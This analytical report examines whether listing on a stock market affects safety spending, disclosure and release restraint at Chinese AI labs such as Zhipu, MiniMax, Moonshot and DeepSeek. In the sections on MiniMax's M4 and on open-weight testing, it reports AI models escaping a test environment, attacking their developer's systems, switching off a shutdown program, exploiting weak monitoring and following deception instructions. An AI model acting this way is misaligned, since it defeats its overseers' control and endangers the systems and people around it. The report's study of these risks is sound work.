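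At the end of 2025, Yang said Moonshot was in no hurry to list. By July 2026, it was telling investors that it could list in Hong Kong within six months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months*). It filed at the start of September. Zhipu and MiniMax had listed in between, so Moonshot's investors could see every day what the public would pay for shares in rival AI firms. Moonshot also needed much more computing power. After launching Kimi K3 in July, it had to stop accepting new subscribers for a time so that it could serve existing ones.

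Moonshot hopes to raise about US$3 billion in a Hong Kong IPO. It has already raised almost as much in two private rounds, so letting investors and staff sell their shares may matter at least as much as the money.

Moonshot already promotes its revenue much as a listed firm does. The day after K3's launch, its president, Zhang Yutong, wrote on social media that ARR from business customers had multiplied and had just had its largest daily rise, 晚点LatePost reported. Moonshot was raising money at about that time and, unlike Zhipu, had no published accounts against which to check the claim.

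Moonshot has also tried to earn money from companies that host its open models. In September it was discussing revenue-sharing agreements with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to China Money Network. Zhipu, which is listed, adopted a similar policy for its newest models. Both labs did this within months of each other, so the cost of computing power is probably a bigger reason than pressure from public shareholders.

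Private investors also seem to have based their valuations on stock-market prices. In July they valued Moonshot at more than US$30 billion, at least 100 times its ARR of US$300 million, while Zhipu's shares traded at 98 times ARR. By late November Zhipu's multiple had fallen to about 11, but Moonshot had no daily share price to fall with it. Private ownership can therefore shield a lab from falling valuations, but only until its IPO. Public investors will then compare Moonshot with Zhipu, and anyone who bought at a US$50 billion valuation could face an immediate loss. That gives Moonshot a strong reason to show fast revenue growth this winter, even before it lists.

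### Who each lab answers to

| Funder | Example | What it probably wants | How it can apply pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder's own business | High-Flyer, at DeepSeek until 2026 | Whatever the founder wants | Reducing the budget |
| Companies that supply or use AI | Tencent and CATL, at DeepSeek | Business deals and access to technology, as well as a profit | Offering or withholding business |
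| State funds | National AI fund, at DeepSeek | Chinese chips, technical progress | Approvals and official support |
| Venture funds | IDG and HSG, at Moonshot | A sale within a few years | Refusing to invest in the next round |
| Banks | Lenders to ByteDance | Interest and repayment | Loan terms |
| Public shareholders | Holders of Zhipu and MiniMax shares | A higher share price | Selling, voting, refusing to buy new shares |

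The goals in the table are inferred from each funder's position, and one investor may have several. Tencent, for example, could profit from DeepSeek's success as a shareholder but lose cloud customers to DeepSeek as a competitor.

Even ByteDance has looked for outside money. It raised its 2026 capital spending plan by a quarter in April, to 200 billion yuan, and was discussing an offshore loan of about US$20 billion, according to 字母榜. Lenders don't share in the gains if a model succeeds, so they have more reason than shareholders to dislike risky spending. ByteDance's profits probably limit this pressure.

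A founder's control protects a lab from funders more reliably than private ownership does. DeepSeek's Liang could suspend a funding round out of annoyance and later raise twice the target. Yan Junjie controls most of the votes at the listed company MiniMax, but still has to sell shares at whatever price the market offers. Moonshot has no public shareholders, but it can't ignore future investors because it needs their money.

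Listed and private labs also share many investors. Tencent owns stakes in DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, IDG has backed DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and Alibaba has stakes in Moonshot and MiniMax. DeepSeek would have preferred investors with no stake in competing labs, but Liu thinks that was never realistic, because nearly every leading Chinese fund had already bought into one. Comparing listed and private labs therefore partly means comparing companies with the same owners, who can bring the same expectations to each.

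## Safety spending and holding models back

Investors can follow an AI firm's revenue, capital spending and test rankings, but they have almost no figures for what it spends on safety. In theory, share-price pressure should reduce this kind of hidden spending most, but the lack of figures makes that hard to test. Outsiders have to rely on firms' promises, published policies, third-party grades and the few occasions when a lab has openly held something back.

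### What counts as safety spending or restraint

Safety spending here means the cost of finding and reducing dangerous model behaviour. It excludes most of what companies call security, such as protecting customers' data from hackers. Filters for banned content are harder to classify, because Chinese law requires them but they may also block instructions for making a weapon. Interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs, is harder still, because understanding a model can help a lab make it more capable as well as safer.

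Computing budgets also combine safety testing with other work. When it launched M4, MiniMax disclosed that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluation take 30% to 40% of its research and development computing power. Evaluation includes tests of coding skill as well as any tests for danger, so safety testing could account for much of that share or almost none of it.

Restraint means delaying, limiting or cancelling a release or a training run because of risk. Withholding a model's weights does not count as restraint unless risk is the reason. MiniMax launched M2.7 on 18 March 2026 without its weights. *MiniMax closes its weights as China's open-source era fades* (ciw.news, 2026) treated this as a possible change of business strategy. MiniMax published the weights on 12 April with support from chipmakers and hosting platforms, according to *Chinese AI startup MiniMax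 open-sources self-evolving M2.7 model* (CnTechPost, 2026). The same 25-day gap would have looked like restraint if MiniMax had announced a safety review in March.

Suppose a new model would add US$200 million to MiniMax's annual recurring revenue. Keeping it off the market for a month would cost the company about US$17 million in sales. Selling access through the API while holding back the weights for a month would not reduce sales and might increase them, because no other company could host the model yet.

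### What listed firms have to disclose

Accounting rules let companies report research and development spending without saying how much of it goes to safety. Their plans for spending the money from share sales are more detailed, but don't give that figure either. Zhipu named safety as a research aim in its July placement without giving an amount, and MiniMax did not list safety at all.

Hong Kong also requires listed companies to publish a yearly report on environmental, social and governance matters. The exchange's code covers emissions, working conditions, product recalls and the protection of customers' data, but it has no measure for dangerous model behaviour. A firm can therefore comply fully without saying whether it has tested if a model can help with a cyberattack. Private labs do not have to publish such a report.

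A prospectus must describe the main risks to the business, including important lawsuits. For MiniMax, these included a copyright case that Disney and two other American studios brought in September 2025. Once listed in Hong Kong, a company must also disclose price-sensitive information as soon as reasonably practicable. If a model caused an accident serious enough to move the share price, Zhipu would have to tell the public because it is listed. Moonshot, which is unlisted, would have to report a similar accident only if another law required it. The duty on listed companies also covers facts that their officers ought reasonably to have known, so avoiding safety tests is not a complete defence.

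### Tang Jie's letter

Tang Jie wrote to Zhipu's staff on 11 July 2026, the day after the company's shares fell 19%. The letter set out a two-year plan, "Touch High", to pursue AGI instead of short-term income from applications. Tang defined AGI as the combined intelligence of all humanity, able to produce original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity.

The plan has the same four research aims as Zhipu's July placement, including safety. Tang wrote that safety was the aim most worth stressing, and promised resources on the order of 10 billion for "mechanistic interpretability", which traces a model's decisions to the activity of its neurons. Tang didn't specify a currency in the letter, but presumably meant yuan.

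Ten billion yuan would be an enormous sum for Zhipu.

| Zhipu's figures | Billion yuan | Size of the pledge by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | 0.72 | 14 times as large |
| Research and development, 2025 | 3.18 | 3.1 times as large |
| Research and development, January–June 2026 | about 2.1 | 4.7 times as large |
| Research share of the July placement | about 15 | Two-thirds as large |

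The revenue and research figures for 2025 appear in 每日经济新闻's report on the letter. The others are converted from Zhipu's results and placement plan.

If Zhipu spent the whole amount within the plan's two years, interpretability alone would cost more per year than the company's entire research budget in early 2026. Even a thousand researchers at 2 million yuan a year each would cost only 4 billion yuan over two years, so most of the rest would have to go on computing power. Tang promised "resources" without defining them, so Zhipu could come closer to the total by counting the cost of training large models that its interpretability team also studies.

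Tang also wrote that speed matters most in the era of large models, and that self-training systems would free progress from the limits of human engineers. That would make safety research more urgent. Tang proposed building ethics and law into a model's basic values instead of adding filters afterwards, but no lab has yet shown a reliable way to do that.

The fall in the shares probably did not prompt the safety promise, because Zhipu had already named safety as an aim when it launched the placement on 8 July, two days before the fall. Only the amount for interpretability was new. But the placement was itself a sale to investors, so Zhipu may still have wanted to please them. A commentary published by 钛媒体 called the letter typical communication with the capital market, because in it Zhipu invited investors to value the company on its chance of reaching AGI instead of on this year's profit.

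Investors did not punish Zhipu for the letter. Its shares closed almost flat on Monday 13 July, while AI shares fell heavily in Hong Kong and on the mainland (Jiang, 2026, *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI*). MiniMax lost 17%, although its founder had also just written to staff about putting AGI first. This contrast suggests that something other than a long-term promise held Zhipu's shares up. Zhipu's shares had fallen twice as far as MiniMax's the previous Friday, so some buyers may have thought them cheap.

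Zhipu's half-year accounts end on 30 June, eleven days before the letter, so they cannot show whether it has begun to spend the money. The annual results, due by the end of March 2027, will be the first to cover the months after the letter, but they will reveal little about this spending if Zhipu again reports research as one total. More useful evidence would be a named interpretability team, its headcount, published papers on Zhipu's own models, or a yearly spending figure.

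### Grades, frameworks and test results

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most detailed outside comparison. The institute is an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies, three of them Chinese, and seven experts graded each one on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

| | Zhipu (listed) | Alibaba Cloud (listed) | DeepSeek (private) |
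|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.88 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | 0.47 (F) |
| Overall grade, winter 2025 | D | D− | D |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F |
| Current harms | C− | C− | D− |
| Safety frameworks | D− | D− | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D− | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D− |

Both listed firms scored higher than DeepSeek, but by much less than they trailed Anthropic, which led with 2.66. The reviewers also attributed all three Chinese firms' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the firms' own leadership on safety. DeepSeek alone cannot represent the other private labs, and the index did not grade Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax, Tencent or Baidu.

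Zhipu listed between the winter and summer editions, and its overall grade slipped from D to D−. DeepSeek's grade fell further, from D to F, although it did not list. The institute added two indicators to the summer edition, on safety incidents and military use, which could explain part of either change.

Outside China, a company's rank does not appear to depend on whether it is listed. Anthropic and OpenAI, both private when the institute gathered its evidence, came first and second, but the privately held French developer Mistral came last. Google DeepMind and Meta, which belong to listed groups, were third and fourth. The institute also found that all four leading companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold.

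Zhipu was the only Chinese company that answered the institute's survey, and the reviewers called it more transparent than its Chinese peers. It had answered an earlier survey in 2025, before it listed, so it did not start answering because of public shareholders.

Zhipu's record on formal promises is weaker. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu and 15 other companies agreed to publish a framework for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below set limits. MiniMax signed later, but the other six labs compared here had not signed by early 2025. The frameworks were due in February 2025, eleven months before Zhipu's IPO, so shareholder pressure cannot explain why Zhipu missed the deadline. The institute reported that Zhipu still had no framework in June 2026, after five months as a listed company.

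In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Zhipu and DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments to test their models for severe threats, set up safety teams and be open about what the models can and cannot do. Listed and private firms signed the same text, which sets no penalty for breaking it.

Few labs have published the test results that such promises imply. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The companies may have run tests in private, and many of the 857 were probably small variants that needed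 less testing than a flagship. The review covered all eight labs compared here, so the low total reflects a practice common to listed and private firms.

Open weights let outsiders do some of the safety testing, because anyone with enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission. In October 2026 a Chinese AI-safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still switch off a program designed to stop it, exploit weak monitoring and, in long tasks, carry out instructions to deceive (AsiaOne, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, 2026). The improvement came while DeepSeek was raising money and preparing to list, but that may not be the cause, because newer models often get better at refusing harmful requests for technical reasons.

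### MiniMax limits M4

MiniMax is the clearest example of a listed Chinese start-up showing restraint. When it launched M4 on 3 December 2026, it removed or weakened some abilities in the public version and offered them only to a limited group of approved Chinese research institutions, according to Ma's *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (2026). It also postponed publishing the weights until it had finished internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hoped would take a few weeks, according to the software directory TrustList's *MiniMax M4* (2026).

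MiniMax had good reason for caution. Ma reports that during tests and training, M4 broke modern, peer-reviewed encryption schemes with no publicly known breaks. It found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software. It also combined several weaknesses to escape its test environment, gain extra control of outside machines and attack MiniMax's own systems, which the company then strengthened. After an open-weight release, MiniMax could not withdraw the model or stop users from training the missing abilities back in.

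MiniMax held back another model, MIM, more completely. MIM broke several ciphers, and MiniMax kept it for internal use and gave access only to vetted researchers, according to the cryptocurrency site CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026). TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) reported that, ten days before launching M4, MiniMax had published papers and code for attacks that an internal model helped discover. Because the attacks targeted experimental schemes, publishing them endangered few real systems. It also let other researchers check the work.

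The company did all this under heavy financial pressure. It was losing money, its shares had traded below their IPO price, and the lock-up on its founders' shares was due to end in early January. This is evidence against a simple version of the theory, in which a firm that needs a higher share price releases everything it can.

But M4's limits probably cost MiniMax little money, because it was already selling access to the model. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release in full also advertises how capable it is. The restricted version could even become a separate product if approved institutions pay for it. American labs have recently gone further. OpenAI said in November that it had paused the training of internal models to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

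The rise in MiniMax's shares after the launch does not show that investors approved of the restrictions. Zhipu was up 20% on the same morning that MiniMax was up 48%, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026), so much of the gain was not specific to MiniMax. 每日经济新闻 said the model's use of Chinese chips was the feature that drew the most attention, and its article on the rise did not mention the safety evaluations.

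The shares rose sharply again on 7 December, reaching HK$175.20 by early afternoon (伊, 2026, *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%*). MiniMax joined the Hang Seng China Enterprises Index the same day. Index funds usually buy at the last close before such a change takes effect, in this case on 4 December, so their purchases may have supported the price on both days. The price data can show only that limiting M4 did not stop investors from buying.

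Zhipu had taken a similar but smaller step in August, when it planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to assess its safety. Alibaba, Tencent and the privately owned Moonshot have also announced new limits on misuse, according to Ma. Her newspaper, Global Times, is state-run and presented the changes as proof that Chinese companies are responsible, so details of what each lab withheld would be more useful than a list of companies.

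### DeepSeek's rules for publishing weights

DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on large-scale risks on the day MiniMax launched M4. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. 刘 explains that DeepSeek will test every model it intends to open without the filters that protect its own app, because the released weights do not include those filters.

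In each of the four areas, DeepSeek compares the new model with models that other developers have already released:

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the relevant safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier of closed models | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
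| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and a recorded safety margin between the remaining risk and DeepSeek's limit |

If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to a different version or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

The comparison with other models makes sense, because publishing weights adds little danger if everyone can already get an equally capable model. But the standard also loosens whenever a competitor publishes something stronger. If MiniMax released M4's weights with most of its cyber skills intact, a DeepSeek model that would have needed committee approval the day before might need only the basic assessment. Two labs with such policies could each loosen the other's standard.

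DeepSeek also judges itself, through a committee of at least seven members from management, safety, legal, product and other teams. The committee invites outside experts only when it sees a need. DeepSeek records the safety margin internally, where outsiders cannot inspect it. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. A private company's shareholders have no public document they can use to hold it to the policy, but a listed DeepSeek could face trouble if it described the policy in a prospectus and then ignored it.

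DeepSeek's safety policy is poor evidence that private ownership favours safety, because the company published it weeks before its planned prospectus. Shanghai's listing guideline treats safety as one sign of technical strength, and a published policy is easy to show a reviewer. DeepSeek had operated as a private lab for more than three years without such a policy.

Regulation could explain DeepSeek's policy without any pressure from investors. The policy's four risk areas almost exactly match those in the European Union's 2025 code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, and European regulators gained the power to enforce the underlying law in August 2026. The committee's minimum size also matches the one China set for research-ethics committees in 2023. A lab that wants customers in both the EU and China has reason to adopt such a policy, whoever its owners are.

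### What Chinese law requires of both groups

Chinese AI rules depend on what a company offers the public, regardless of who owns its shares. Since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before opening the service to the public in mainland China. The rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. MiniMax runs MIM internally, and a lab could run a dangerous model the same way without the assessment or registration.

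The official tests concentrate on what a model writes. Under technical requirements issued in 2024, a developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The questions cover matters such as banned political content, discrimination and privacy, but do little to measure whether a model can break into a computer network. Listed and private labs are therefore legally required to spend something on safety, but mostly on testing that would not have caught M4's escape from its test environment.

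The Chinese state is extending its testing of large models. By July 2026 it had begun building a safety benchmark that covers problems such as data leaks and invented answers, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). That month analysts also warned that Beijing might soon tighten its rules on open-weight models as systems like GLM-5.2 approached the frontier, according to *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026). Because MiniMax and DeepSeek depend on open weights for much of their reputation, they may have limited their releases partly to show that they did not need stricter rules.

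### The companion-app rules and MiniMax's shares

China's rules on AI companions have kept virtual companions from minors since 15 July 2026. They are a useful test of how investors react to safety regulation because they affect a product that MiniMax sells. A December 2025 draft of the rules also called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and for a person to take over the conversation if a user talked about suicide.

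MiniMax's shares rose 13% on the day the rules took effect, according to a 每日经济新闻 headline, compared with 8.25% for Zhipu, which does not depend on companion apps. This does not mean investors welcomed the rules. They had known the date in advance, and MiniMax's shares had fallen 17% two days earlier, so the gain may have been a rebound.

A proper event study would look at the day investors first learned of the rules, but regulators published the draft on 27 December 2025, 13 days before MiniMax began trading. Buyers in the IPO knew about the proposal and still paid the top price in the range. MiniMax also had limited exposure, since the rules apply only in mainland China and it earned most of its 2025 revenue elsewhere. By the first half of 2026, all its consumer apps supplied little more than a third of revenue, and companion apps were only part of that.

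ByteDance also runs a companion app in China and must follow the same rules as MiniMax. Researchers could compare how each firm's app checks users' ages and responds to someone in distress. If one firm did only the minimum while the other added stronger protections, the difference would be better evidence of how listing affects safety than share prices would.

Investors can react strongly when a safety story threatens a company's access to chips or customers. On 15 January 2024, Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell more than 11% after the South China Morning Post reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had tested their own system on Baidu's Ernie model. Baidu denied any partnership with the researchers. The fall most likely reflected fear of American sanctions rather than concern about what Ernie might do. The case still gives listed firms a reason to keep their models away from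 some users, but an equally good reason not to disclose who those users are.

### Whether investors would resist safety work

The direct cost of safety work is small next to these firms' other spending. This weakens the usual argument for expecting shareholder pressure to do harm, which is that safety work costs money and brings in no revenue. At 5% of its research budget, MiniMax's safety spending would have been about US$15 million in the first half of 2026, and cutting all of it would have reduced the adjusted loss by only about 5%. Investors who accept a loss of nearly US$300 million for the sake of growth have little reason to object to spending that amount on safety.

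Delaying a release costs a firm much more than employing a safety team. A firm that holds back a flagship model for three months may lose customers, its place in test rankings and its best chance to sell shares, and its investors will notice at once. Shareholder pressure is therefore more likely to affect when a lab releases a model, and whether it acts on a bad test result, than whether it employs a safety team. A lab could have a well-funded team and still overrule it just before a share sale. Safety staff numbers wouldn't show this, so a public record of who can stop a release would be at least as useful as a spending figure.

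A counterargument is that listing makes risks harder to hide. Disclosure duties and the threat of shareholder lawsuits give managers a financial reason to learn about a danger before it becomes a scandal. The effect is weaker in Hong Kong, which has no American-style class actions, so small investors in Zhipu or MiniMax would struggle to sue together. The regulator can still take a company to court on their behalf.

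Disclosure rules can also produce long lists of vague warnings. A company protects itself by telling investors that its models might cause harm, whether or not it has tested them. It may also become more cautious about publishing test results, because a future plaintiff could use detailed findings against it. That could help explain why few Chinese models come with safety results, although private labs publish few as well.

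Both arguments assume that the company would bear the harm. Shareholders should care about an accident that would bring fines or drive customers away. They have much less financial reason to care about harm to strangers that nobody can trace to the model, a particular problem with open weights because users can alter a model and run it anywhere. Private owners also have less reason to care about such harm, unless they care about it for its own sake. Liang and Tang may, but Liang would be safer delaying a model for the public's benefit, because he will probably keep a majority of DeepSeek's votes after an IPO, while Tang's group holds less than a third of Zhipu's.

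If the outside evaluators find a serious problem with M4, MiniMax will soon have to choose between releasing the weights openly, as it promised, and delaying them longer. It would face that choice at about the time its founders become free to sell their shares. Publishing the evaluators' report and withholding the weights would be much stronger evidence of restraint than a pause of a few weeks that ends on schedule.
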